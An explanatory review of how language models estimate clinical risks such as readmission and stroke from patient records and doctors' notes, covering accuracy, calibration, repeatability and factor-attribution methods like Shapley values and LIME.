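# Transparency and trust in clinical risk prediction by language models from doctors' notes and patient records

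## How a language model turns notes and records into a risk estimate

Clinical risk prediction means estimating how likely a patient is to have a specific event, such as a stroke or a return to hospital, within a set period. Hospitals have long done this with short formulas. One of them, LACE, can be worked out on paper from four items: the length of the stay, whether it began as an emergency, a score for chronic diseases, and the number of emergency visits in the past six months. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses LACE as a baseline for its own model.

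Language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text, can do the same job with far more material because they can read what doctors and nurses write. They produce a risk estimate, which is the probability that the event will happen to this patient in the stated time. Often they also give an explanation listing the factors that supposedly raised or lowered the estimate. The calculation uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so nobody can check it on paper any more, which makes the explanation, and how far to trust it, very important.

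### What the record holds

*A scoping review of using Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an electronic health record as holding a patient's demographics, medicines, laboratory results, vital signs, billing information and notes. Some of this is stored as codes and numbers, which make up the tabular record. Diagnoses, for instance, usually appear as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The rest is free text, such as progress notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports.

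A hypothetical 78-year-old patient has heart failure and was admitted to hospital twice in the past year. The tabular record includes these facts, but it has no field for missed doses, which a nurse recorded in a note.

Doctors' notes often contain information that coded records lack. In *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, researchers at Nantes University Hospital ran a language model over French clinical notes and found at least one social circumstance, such as living conditions or alcohol use, for 95.8% of patients. ICD codes gave one for only 2.8%. In Amsterdam, ten Hoope, Welvaars and colleagues (2025) reviewed the files of 1,120 unplanned readmissions for *Applying text-mining to clinical notes* and found that the patient lived alone in 328 of them and was probably not taking medicines as prescribed in 24. Doctors often record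 the reason for stopping a drug only in free text, according to *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* (Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues, 2026). Notes also convey doubt, which a diagnosis code cannot express. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* found words expressing doubt in 71% of 54,936 admission notes.

Notes are messy, though, and much of their content is old. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, found that 50.1% of the words in 104 million notes duplicated earlier documentation. Copying also carries errors forward. In one intensive care unit, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, checked the copied passages in 173 notes by junior doctors and found at least one mistake in 86%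 of the notes. One doctor had copied "No new imaging" from two days before, although the patient had just had two scans. The sentence about missed doses could also be out of date, describing a problem that has since been solved.

Programs can also misread negation. Doctors often write down what a patient does not have, and a program that extracts "fall" from "She slipped but did not fall" (an example in *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*) records a fall that did not happen. *MedError* sorted 1,187 mistakes in extracting facts from notes into 25 classes, and negation was among the three most frequent. Programs can also assign a fact to the wrong person or time. The Amsterdam programs attributed a mother's language barrier to the patient, and read "was home alone", which described where someone was when a symptom began, as living alone.

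Finally, notes repeat the tabular record. Medication lists and similar coded data are copied into the text, as *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* describes. The model may therefore receive a heart failure diagnosis once as a code and six more times in prose, but these seven mentions are not independent evidence. The repetition also makes it harder to tell later which input changed the estimate, because the diagnosis remains in the text even if the code is deleted.

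### The two events

A risk estimate means little without a defined event and time period. Readmission, for example, means a new hospital admission within 30 days of discharge. Jiang and colleagues labelled a discharge note "readmitted" if their hospitals' records contained an admission note for the same patient within the next 30 days. They included admissions for any cause, so a planned return for surgery counted the same as a relapse.

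A stroke is a sudden loss of blood supply to part of the brain, or a bleed into it. A stroke prediction needs a stated period, such as one year or ten, counted from the day of the estimate. A steady risk of 1% a year comes to about 9.6% over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰), so either number can be correct for the same patient. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) includes a prompt for the probability that a person "will have a stroke". The prompt gives no period, so nobody can properly check the answer against what happens.

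### From a table row to text

Language models take in text, so somebody has to turn the tabular record into text first. There are many ways to do it. Here are the invented patient's three fields in four of them:

| Format | Result |
|---|---|
| Comma-separated | `age, heart_failure, admissions_past_year` / `78, 1, 2` |
| JSON (named fields) | `{"age": 78, "heart_failure": true, "admissions_past_year": 2}` |
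| Template sentences | Age: 78 years. Diagnosis: heart failure. Admissions in the past year: 2. |
| Narrative | A 78-year-old with heart failure, admitted to hospital twice in the past year. |

*Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2025) used an even plainer format, a list with one line per code, such as "Systolic blood pressure (mmHg): 148". A language model can at least read any description written out in place of a code, whereas an older model with a fixed vocabulary recognised only 16% of the codes in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. Converting table rows to text also puts them in the same form as notes. *From Structured Data to Clinical Notes* describes models that learned cardiovascular risk from tabular data and kept strong accuracy when they received notes instead.

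Format made little difference in Hegselmann and colleagues' tests. On a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the plain list averaged 0.769 and JSON 0.764. The choice of entries mattered more. To save space, they kept only the latest entry for each code, and when they kept the first instead, the score fell to 0.721. Keeping one entry per code can also lose information. If the 78-year-old's two admissions carry the same code, for example, only one appears in the list.

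Other models are more sensitive to format. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, compared five formats and found that the open-source models they tested did well with JSON, while smaller models did better with a narrative. However, facts can change when a language model writes the narrative. Maliha and Kabir (2026), in *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, had a model rewrite 1,190 patient records as short narratives and then extracted the values again. The extracted values matched the originals well but not perfectly, with an average match of 94.61%.

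### A model fine-tuned on labelled notes

The oldest of three common designs starts with a network trained to process notes in general. For their readmission model, NYUTron, Jiang and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in millions of notes and trained a network to fill in the gaps. The resulting network can convert a note into a row of 768 numbers, but it has not yet been trained to estimate risk.

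Next comes fine-tuning, which is further training on examples with known outcomes. The developers remove the part that guesses words and attach a linear classifier. This multiplies each number in the row by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *h* is the row of numbers for the note, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. Training adjusts the weights, and the network underneath them, to make a penalty as small as possible:

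penalty = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where *y* is 1 if the patient came back and 0 if not. For a patient who did come back, an estimate of 0.8 costs 0.22 and an estimate of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes hurt most. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, start from the same arrangement, with one note going in and one probability coming out, to predict deaths and long stays in intensive care.

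The model outputs a single number with no accompanying words, and that number can reflect only the text the model receives. Jiang and colleagues cut off every discharge note at 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, so the model would not receive a remark about missed doses on the second page.

### A general model asked for a probability

Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, write text one token at a time. A developer can start using one without labelled notes. The developer pastes the record into a prompt, adds a question and asks for a number. The stroke prompt with no time period contains the person's fields as JSON, followed by instructions to give a short explanation and then one number between 0 and 1. For the 78-year-old, the prompt could include the three fields, the nurse's note and a question about readmission within 30 days.

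A language model can produce a risk estimate in two ways. It can write a number such as "0.31", as it writes any other text. Alternatively, the developer can ask for a Yes or a No and read the probability that the model assigns to each word before writing it, as Hegselmann and colleagues did with their generative models. The two methods may give different estimates.

A generative model can also train for the task. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, took the notes from 702 hospital admissions and cut each series at a random moment. The model saw only what came before the cut, and the later notes settled the answer. In their made-up illustration, a patient with severe pneumonia needs more and more oxygen 48 hours after admission, and the question is whether this patient will need a breathing tube before leaving hospital. (A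 separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the 6,900 questions and also decided the answers, so its misreadings would end up in the labels.)

During training, the model wrote four separate chains of reasoning for each question, each with a probability. Its reward was y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), where p is the probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the classifier's penalty with the sign flipped. The reward didn't depend on whether the reasoning accurately described how the model reached the probability. The design is convenient because one model can handle dialysis, transfusion or death, with only the question changing.

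### A language model that feeds a conventional predictor

In a hybrid, the language model reads the text, and a conventional predictor, such as logistic regression (the weighted sum described above) or a collection of decision trees, calculates the final risk estimate.

The simplest hybrid adds a field to the table. The language model extracts "misses doses: yes" from the notes, and the predictor treats this like age or diagnosis. An advantage of this approach is that a doctor can check the field against the note, which is useful because the extraction can be wrong. For example, ten Hoope and colleagues trained a program, much smaller than today's language models, to spot missed or refused medicines. In its first test, it caught 75% of the cases, but 44% of the files it flagged were false alarms. On a separate set of notes, it caught 90%, with 1% false alarms.

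Another kind of hybrid passes on numbers instead of facts. Hegselmann and colleagues' main system converted each record, written out as text, into a long row of numbers called an embedding, then used logistic regression to make predictions from it. This system doesn't deserve logistic regression's reputation for being easy to inspect, because none of the numbers stands for heart failure or missed doses, so a doctor can't interpret a large weight on one of them.

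In KAMELEON, the system described in *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction* (2026), a fine-tuned language model reads the notes and writes a prediction with its reasons. Another program converts those reasons into 384 numbers. A conventional classifier then produces the final estimate from these numbers, the language model's prediction, the vital signs, the laboratory results and the coded diagnoses. The written reasons are therefore an input to the final estimate, but they explain the language model's own prediction, which may differ from that estimate.

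### Judging the estimates

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC). Suppose two patients who came back had estimates of 0.30 and 0.12, and three who stayed home had 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Pairing each patient who came back with each who stayed home gives six pairs. The patient who came back has the higher estimate in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The C-index applies the same idea to predictions where the time until the event also matters.

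Halving all five estimates would change every patient's stated risk but not the ranking, so the AUC would stay the same. The AUC does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between estimated and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given an estimate of 20% should have the event. If only 10 do, the model's estimate is twice the observed risk, however well it ranks patients. Wang and colleagues, who developed CURA, say that studies of clinical language models have mostly reported discrimination, and they warn that fine-tuning often makes a model overconfident.

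A hospital usually needs a cut-off, called the decision threshold, to act on an estimate. NYUTron's threshold was 7%, so a patient with an estimated 8% risk of readmission counted as a predicted readmission. A "high-risk" label therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the event is likely, and a doctor who sees the label without the threshold could easily misjudge the patient's risk.

Two more measures, recall and precision, describe the effect of a threshold. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients and 100 of them are readmitted. The model flags 300 patients, including 80 of those 100. Recall is the share of events that the model flagged, which is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged patients who had the event, which is 80 out of 300, or about 27%. Lowering the threshold never lowers recall, but it usually adds false alarms. False alarms are a bigger problem when the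 event is rare. Only about 4% of the patients in KAMELEON's data were readmitted, and at a recall of 0.79 its precision was 0.13, or roughly one true readmission for every eight flags.

### Two meanings of transparency

People who ask for a transparent model may want information about the system or an explanation of a particular patient's estimate. Information about the system includes what data it learned from, how its developers tested it, and where it does badly. Jiang and colleagues give a lot of this. They list the hospitals and years behind their notes, the departments they left out, the 512-token cut and the threshold, and they report that performance varied between departments, patient groups and months. These details are useful to a hospital deciding whether to install the model, but they don't explain why the 78-year-old's estimate is 31% and not 12%, which that patient's doctor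 may want to know.

Transparency about a single estimate is meant to answer that, usually through a factor-level explanation. For this patient, the explanation might list heart failure, the two admissions and the missed doses as raising the risk. Developers can calculate this list, for instance with Shapley values, which divide an estimate among its inputs, or have the model write it. One of KAMELEON's printed samples goes through a patient's heart failure, diabetes, recent procedures and complicated medicines, and concludes that readmission is likely.

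Either kind can exist without the other. NYUTron has long documentation but returns only a probability, while a chatbot can give fluent reasons for a stroke estimate even if nobody has tested its estimates on stroke patients. A doctor may well need both. Suppose the list for the 78-year-old leaves out the missed doses. The model may have given them little weight, or the sentence about them may have been cut because it came after the 512th token. The list looks the same in both cases, and the doctor could learn that the note was cut only from the system's documentation.

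## Accuracy, calibration and repeatability of the estimates

A doctor who sees a risk estimate of 31% for a patient can ask for the reasons behind it or how well the model has done on other patients. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that current explanation methods can't reliably justify a decision about one patient, and that thorough testing is a more direct route to safe use. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and that was reasonable because they had good evidence that it was effective.

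A common objection to relying on test scores is that they are averages. A model can do well over 10,000 patients and still be badly wrong about the patient being treated, and the doctor can't tell this from the score. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* raises a related concern, that language models reproduce patterns from many past cases without understanding the disease process. On this view, an explanation could help the doctor recognize that the patient is an exception.

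This reply depends on the explanation being faithful, which is a separate matter. Even a faithful explanation can't make up for an estimate that ranks patients no better than chance, so the estimate has to pass separate tests first.

### Language models against conventional predictors

Many of these tests use MIMIC, a public collection of records from one Boston hospital. In REACT-LLM, Wang and colleagues gave 15 general language models the tabular records of intensive care patients, without training them on the task, and compared them with six conventional predictors trained on 6,600 patients from the same data. On the older MIMIC records, 13 of the 15 language models had an AUC below 0.5 for readmission, which is worse than chance. The language models were much better at predicting death in hospital, where the best reached 0.870, against 0.909 for the best conventional predictor. This may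 be because general medical knowledge helps a model recognise severe illness, whereas readmission depends more on local factors such as how early a ward sends people home.

The comparison was uneven because only the conventional predictors were trained on the hospital's own patients. The records also contained no notes, which removed the language models' main advantage. But Wang and colleagues left the conventional predictors at their default settings, so these predictors could probably have done better too.

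In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate system, again without notes. One language model summarised each coded record, and a smaller text model classified the summary. They compared this with a method that counted how often each of 388 categories of diagnosis and drug appeared, in the past year and before it, and passed the counts to a conventional predictor. They also tested a network pretrained on sequences of medical codes. Across eight tasks, including readmission and a first diagnosis of pancreatic cancer, counting had the best AUC in five, the language models in three and the pretrained network in none. The split between counting and the language models was nearly even, but counting is much simpler to run and inspect.

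In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that some general models, given only a prompt, predicted readmission from notes much better than GatorTron, a clinical language model fine-tuned for the task. On tabular records, fully trained conventional networks did better than the general models. But when those networks were trained on only ten patients, the best network's score fell to 0.703, below the best general model's 0.739. A hospital with few labelled cases might therefore prefer the general model.

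The results on notes call for some caution. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.976 for death in hospital but only 0.582 for readmission. The higher score may reflect leakage, where the input already reveals the outcome, for instance because a note mentions the death. To avoid this, KAMELEON, the hybrid that combines notes with tabular data, excludes discharge summaries and notes written after the outcome.

In *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction*, KAMELEON predicted readmission with an AUC of 0.845, compared with 0.673 for the same kind of tree-based classifier using the table alone. KAMELEON's AUC fell to 0.699 without the language model's written reasons as an input. But only about 92 of the 2,425 test patients were readmitted, so these figures are not very precise. The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.498, is also doubtful,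 because Claude's reported accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are consistent with each other only if about 20% of the patients were readmitted, and the rate in the test set was 3.8%.

Results from 2026 are mixed. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, used an open model small enough to run on a laptop and reported about the same AUC for readmission as XGBoost (a collection of decision trees) trained on up to 1,000 patients. They had adapted their model on notes from MIMIC, the same database the test patients came from, and this may have helped it. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), a language model without task training caught 77% of readmissions with a precision of 24%, while XGBoost caught 64% with a precision of 37%. A system built on the language model Mistral-7B had the best balance of precision and recall on all four tasks.

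| Comparison (readmission, AUC) | Input | Conventional or older model | Newer language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Table | 0.733 | 0.523 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Table | 0.825 | 0.739 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Notes | 0.760 | 0.876 |
| KAMELEON | Table alone, or table and notes | 0.673 | 0.845 |
| Lee and colleagues | Table | 0.684 | 0.671 |

The rows involve different patients, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

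The newest commercial model in these comparisons is GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and companies have released stronger ones since. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, asked it to predict death in intensive care and the onset of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within six hours, from vital signs and laboratory results. It scored 0.839 for death and 0.722 for sepsis. GRU-D, a small neural network trained for each task, scored 0.871 and 0.897. TRIAGE, their own language model with four billion parameters, scored 0.873 and 0.893 after training, so training on the task seems to matter more here than size. They didn't run GPT-5.1 on MIMIC because MIMIC's terms of use forbid sending its records to outside language model services. This restriction may partly explain why tests of the latest models are scarce.

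### The same ranking with different risks

Suppose that two models have the same AUC for readmission, but Model A gives the 78-year-old a risk of 15% and Model B gives 40%. This can easily happen. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so 15% corresponds to odds of 0.176 and 40% to odds of 0.667, which is 3.78 times as high. If Model B's odds are 3.78 times Model A's for every patient, the estimates look like this:

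| Invented patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No chronic illness | 5% | 17% |
| The 78-year-old | 15% | 40% |
| Four admissions in the past year | 30% | 62% |

Both models rank the patients in the same order, so their AUCs are identical, but their different risk estimates can change a patient's care. A hospital that sends a nurse to everyone with an estimated risk above 25% would send one to the 78-year-old if it used Model B but not if it used Model A.

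Suppose Model A estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital at 15% and Model B estimates it at 40%. One patient's outcome can't show which model is right, because the patient could return or not return under either estimate. That takes a calibration check on a group of similar patients. If 15 of 100 such patients returned, Model A's estimates are right and Model B's are far too high.

MedJev had an extreme form of this problem. Its AUC for death in hospital was 0.926, slightly above XGBoost's 0.902, but its average estimate was 31.2% when only 2.6% of the patients died. Lee and colleagues measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the mean estimate and the observed death rate across groups of patients with similar estimates, weighted by group size. A perfect score is zero, and MedJev scored 0.286.

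They corrected the estimates with a formula that has just two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

new p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·log(p / (1 − p)) + b))

The developers choose *a* and *b* to fit patients with known outcomes. In the invented example, *a* = 1 and *b* = −1.33 would turn Model B's 40% back into 15%. As long as *a* is positive, the order of the patients doesn't change. MedJev's calibration error fell to 0.007, and its AUC stayed at 0.926.

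With only 50 labelled patients, the error was about 0.03, which is larger than the death rate itself. The correction also came from patients at the same hospital, so a hospital with a different death rate would need its own correction. The correction does not improve poor ranking either, and MedJev's AUC for readmission was 0.671 before and after it.

Two well-calibrated models can give different estimates for the same patient. Suppose Model A uses only the table and estimates a 15% risk of readmission for each of 100 patients with heart failure and two recent admissions, of whom 15 are readmitted. Model B also uses the notes. It estimates 40% for the 20 patients who miss doses, of whom 8 are readmitted, and about 9% for the other 80, of whom 7 are readmitted. Both models' estimates match the observed rates, and Model B could still have the same overall AUC as Model A if it does worse on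 other kinds of patients. For the 78-year-old, who misses doses, 40% is the more informative estimate.

The strongest argument for distrusting averages is that a model's estimates can be well calibrated, meaning right for groups of patients, even when the model hasn't used everything important about an individual patient.

### Written numbers and output-layer probabilities

The number that a generative model writes can differ from the probability that its output layer, the last stage of the calculation, assigns to an answer such as Yes. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to extract it when the permitted answers are HIGH and LOW. The researchers added up the probabilities of the different spellings of each answer, such as "High" and "HIGH", and then calculated:

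p = q(HIGH) / (q(HIGH) + q(LOW))

If a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the word HIGH and 0.67 to LOW, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.31 for HIGH. This is the probability that the model writes HIGH rather than LOW, and it may not match the share of such patients who have the event. A risk estimate that the model writes as a number may not match it either, because models learn to write numbers from text, and people tend to write round ones.

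Jang and colleagues compared written risk estimates with those from the output layer for 3,228 intensive care patients, asking for the risk of death without any reasoning first. The numbers written by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, took only 55 different values, and seven of those covered 75% of the patients. The output layer gave 1,375 values. The many patients who share a written number can't be ranked against each other, even if the number is about right for them as a group. When Chung, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Capabilities in Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prognostication*, asked GPT-4 Turbo how many minutes patients would spend in the recovery room after surgery, its answers also bunched at a few values and rarely went above 180. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning removed the bunching, but the predictions remained poor.

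Output-layer probabilities also tend to rank patients better. Jang and colleagues report that *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) found this across six open models and five medical datasets, with the biggest differences for small models and uneven data.

But a finer scale isn't necessarily more accurate. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models on 660 hospital patients and found that both methods did about as well as chance, with average AUCs of 0.499 for output-layer probabilities and 0.509 for written numbers. The output-layer probabilities all lay between 0.323 and 0.337, so every patient received practically the same estimate. The models had to say whether patients had a condition such as heart failure, which is diagnosis and not prediction,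 but the study obtained probabilities in the same two ways.

Asking for reasons first can spoil the output-layer probability. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned before answering, it gave one of the two outcomes a probability of at least 0.9998 for every patient. Jang and colleagues found that 72% of its explanations ended with a verdict, such as a statement that the patient would probably die. Such a verdict makes the next word almost certain, so the output-layer probability mostly reflects what the model has just written. The written number may then be the better choice, and Jang and colleagues used it for GPT-5.1. Asking many times and counting the answers beat the written number only after about 30 responses per patient.

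Studies also define a model's "confidence" differently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) documents that some use the probability of the answer alone, while others average over every token in the reasoning. A hospital told that a model's confidence is well calibrated therefore needs to know which measure the developers tested.

### Different answers for the same patient

A generative model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Jang and colleagues sampled ten responses from gpt-oss-120b for one intensive care patient. One response listed only signs of deterioration and predicted death, while another listed only signs of stabilisation and predicted survival. A doctor who saw only one of these responses would probably find it reasonable.

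Developers can remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable token, as Wang and colleagues did for REACT-LLM. The doctor then gets the same response each time, but it may still be only one of two explanations that the model could have generated. An output-layer probability taken without any reasoning avoids this problem because it involves no random choice. Lee and colleagues ran a sample of cases through two versions of MedJev's software and got identical probabilities.

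Small changes to the prompt can have an even larger effect. In *ReMedi* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly predicted no readmission for 44% of the patients who were not readmitted when the prompt asked for a direct answer. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, that fell to 3%, so the model was predicting readmission for nearly everyone. In the study by Gao, Myers and colleagues, adding the patient's sex to the description reduced the calibration error of one model's written estimates for heart failure from 0.77 to 0.01. Such a large change from one added word suggests that the good score was largely luck.

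Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), which tested how language models interpret probability words, found that consistency and calibration were only loosely related. Model B could give the 78-year-old a 40% risk a thousand times in a row and be wrong every time. A hospital therefore needs to test the exact combination of model, prompt and settings it plans to use, and test it again when any of them changes.

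### Detecting an event instead of predicting it

*LLMs for clinical risk prediction* (Rezk, Cabanillas Silva and Dahlweid, 2024), an early test of GPT-4, compared it with a conventional system, clinalytix, at predicting delirium, a sudden state of confusion, from the records of 190 hospital patients. GPT-4 identified 57 of the 92 patients with delirium and raised one false alarm, while clinalytix identified 87 and raised five. All three researchers worked at Dedalus Healthcare, apparently the maker of clinalytix, so they had an interest in the result. GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because it could take in only 8,000 tokens, so the researchers deleted the oldest parts of longer records.

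GPT-4 often gave no probability and instead returned a statement that it had too little information. In some of the cases it missed, its explanation listed the right warning signs but classed the patient as not at risk because delirium had not yet begun, even though the prompt clearly specified future risk.

Both sides of the dispute can cite this case. Counting the missed patients was enough to reveal the failure, without any explanation. The written reasons then suggested a cause, which the count alone could not do. They did not prove it, since the researchers warned that such reasons may not reflect how GPT-4 reached its answer. A doctor who saw only the list of warning signs would have had no reason for suspicion, because all of them were correct.

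## Factor contributions calculated from the model's behaviour

Developers can calculate an explanation from the behaviour of a model such as GPT-4 instead of asking it for its reasons. They change something in the patient's record, run the model again and measure how far the risk estimate moves. The result is a factor contribution, a number that shows how much one factor, such as missed doses, raised or lowered the estimate. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) calls the explanation of single outputs local explainability and distinguishes it from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings.

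### Deleting one factor at a time

The simplest method is a deletion test. The developer removes one factor, leaves the rest of the record alone and subtracts the new estimate from the old one. Suppose a readmission model gives the 78-year-old these estimates, depending on which of two factors the record includes:

| Factors in the record | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12% |
| Earlier admissions only | 20% |
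| Missed doses only | 16% |
| Both | 34% |

Deleting the earlier admissions lowers the estimate by 18 points, from 34% to 16%. Deleting the missed doses instead lowers it by 14 points, to 20%. These drops add up to 32 points, but the full estimate is only 22 points above the 12% estimate for a record with neither factor. On their own, the earlier admissions add 8 points and the missed doses add 4. When both are present, they add another 10. Either deletion removes those 10 points, so adding the two drops counts them twice.

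The mismatch between the summed contributions and the predicted risk can be much larger. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) ran deletion tests on QCancer, a formula for cancer risk. One of their fictional patients is a 65-year-old woman who smokes heavily and has trouble swallowing. Her estimated risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet is 31.9%. The trouble swallowing accounts for 30.8 points, her age for 28.7, indigestion for 22.1, smoking for 17.7 and loss of appetite for 11.3, while her weight takes off 2.2. These add up to about 108 points, more than three times her estimated risk. Each number correctly measures how much the estimate changes when that factor alone is removed (without the trouble swallowing, it would fall to about 1%), but the numbers can't be read as shares of the risk.

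### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid the double counting. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the factors. The developer starts with neither factor, adds them one at a time and records how much each one moves the estimate. Since the result depends on the order, the developer averages over every possible order:

| Order | Earlier admissions | Missed doses |
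|---|---|---|
| Admissions added first | 20 − 12 = 8 | 34 − 20 = 14 |
| Missed doses added first | 34 − 16 = 18 | 16 − 12 = 4 |
| Average | 13 | 9 |

The contributions are 13 and 9 points, which add up to the 22-point rise. For any number of factors, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of factor *i*, *F* is the set of all factors, and *S* is a set of factors that doesn't include *i*. |S| is the number of factors in *S*, and f(S) is the estimate with only those factors present. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. With two factors, this share is always ½. The second bracket is the change in the estimate from adding *i* to *S*.

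Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used SHAP method on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per factor, only Shapley values meet three conditions. First, the starting value and the contributions must add up to the model's estimate. Second, a missing factor must get a contribution of zero. Third, a factor's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the factor's effect grows or stays the same, whatever the other inputs are.

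An explanation can meet all three and still leave out something a doctor would want to know. Suppose another model gives the same patient 12% with neither factor, 25% with earlier admissions only, 21% with missed doses only and 34% with both. Its contributions are also 13 and 9, so its chart would look identical to the original model's. But in this model missed doses always add 9 points, whereas in the original they add 4 points for a patient with no earlier admissions and 14 for a patient who has had some.

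Critics have also questioned whether these conditions are the right ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theory problem doesn't match what people want explanations for, and advises against using the values outside narrow settings. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a factor irrelevant to a prediction can get a non-zero value and a relevant one can get zero. Averaging can easily produce a zero. For example, if a factor adds 6 points on its own but subtracts 6 when another is present, its average contribution is zero, although it changes the estimate in both cases. The proof doesn't establish how often such cases occur in clinical models.

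Computation is a more practical problem. Exact contributions for two factors require four estimates, but 20 factors require 2²⁰, or about a million. There are fast exact methods for decision trees, but developers using a language model usually have to sample the possible combinations, and each one takes a full run of the model. Random sampling also makes the results vary, and a contribution of 4 points means little if repeated calculations for the same record differ by 5.

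### LIME

Another popular method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work with any classifier. For a doctor's note, it goes like this:

1. List the words in the note.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of words removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the estimates.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
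5. Fit a simple weighted sum that predicts these estimates from the words that are present, using only a few words.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. The sum is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complicated one, and it only has to be accurate for records similar to this patient's.

LIME's contributions depend on how much weight it gives each version of the record, based on how closely that version resembles the original. If all four versions of the 78-year-old's record count equally, the best-fitting sum is a baseline of 9.5% plus 13 percentage points for earlier admissions and 9 for missed doses. These contributions match the Shapley values, but the total is 31.5%, not the model's 34%. If a record with one deletion counts half as much as the original and a record with two counts a quarter as much, the contributions become 14.7 and 10.7 points. Lundberg and Lee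 showed that this kind of fit produces exact Shapley values with one set of weights, but not with LIME's usual weights, which its developers chose by rule of thumb.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews. Each classifier used at most ten words per review, and the researchers knew which ones. On average, LIME found more than 90% of those words. It may do worse on a large language model, where the meaning of a word depends heavily on its neighbours and LIME's weighted sum may fit the model's output badly even for small changes to the text. The developer can at least measure how well the sum fits and report that with the explanation.

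### When the note repeats the table

Now suppose, ignoring the missed doses, that the 78-year-old's note only repeats the earlier admissions already in the table. The model's estimate is 12% with neither source and 20% with the table, the note or both. Whichever source is added first raises the estimate by 8 percentage points and the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 4 points. But deleting just one source leaves the estimate at 20%, because the other still contains the admissions.

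Both results are correct but easy to misread. A developer who runs only deletion tests could conclude that earlier admissions don't affect the model's estimate, although deleting both copies would lower it by 8 points. Looking only at the Shapley values could lead the developer to think that the note adds 4 points' worth of information to the table, when it adds none.

Patro, Subhadarsani and Badam (2026), in *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction*, seem to make the second mistake. They had a large table of hospital stays by patients with diabetes but no notes, so they wrote a program that generated a note for each stay from the fields in the table, then trained a model on both. Two numbers derived from the notes ranked among the 15 most influential inputs, and Patro and colleagues took this as confirmation that the notes contributed signal missing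 from the table. But notes generated from the table could hardly contain anything new about the patients. The AUC also fell slightly, from 0.648 with the table alone to 0.638 with everything included.

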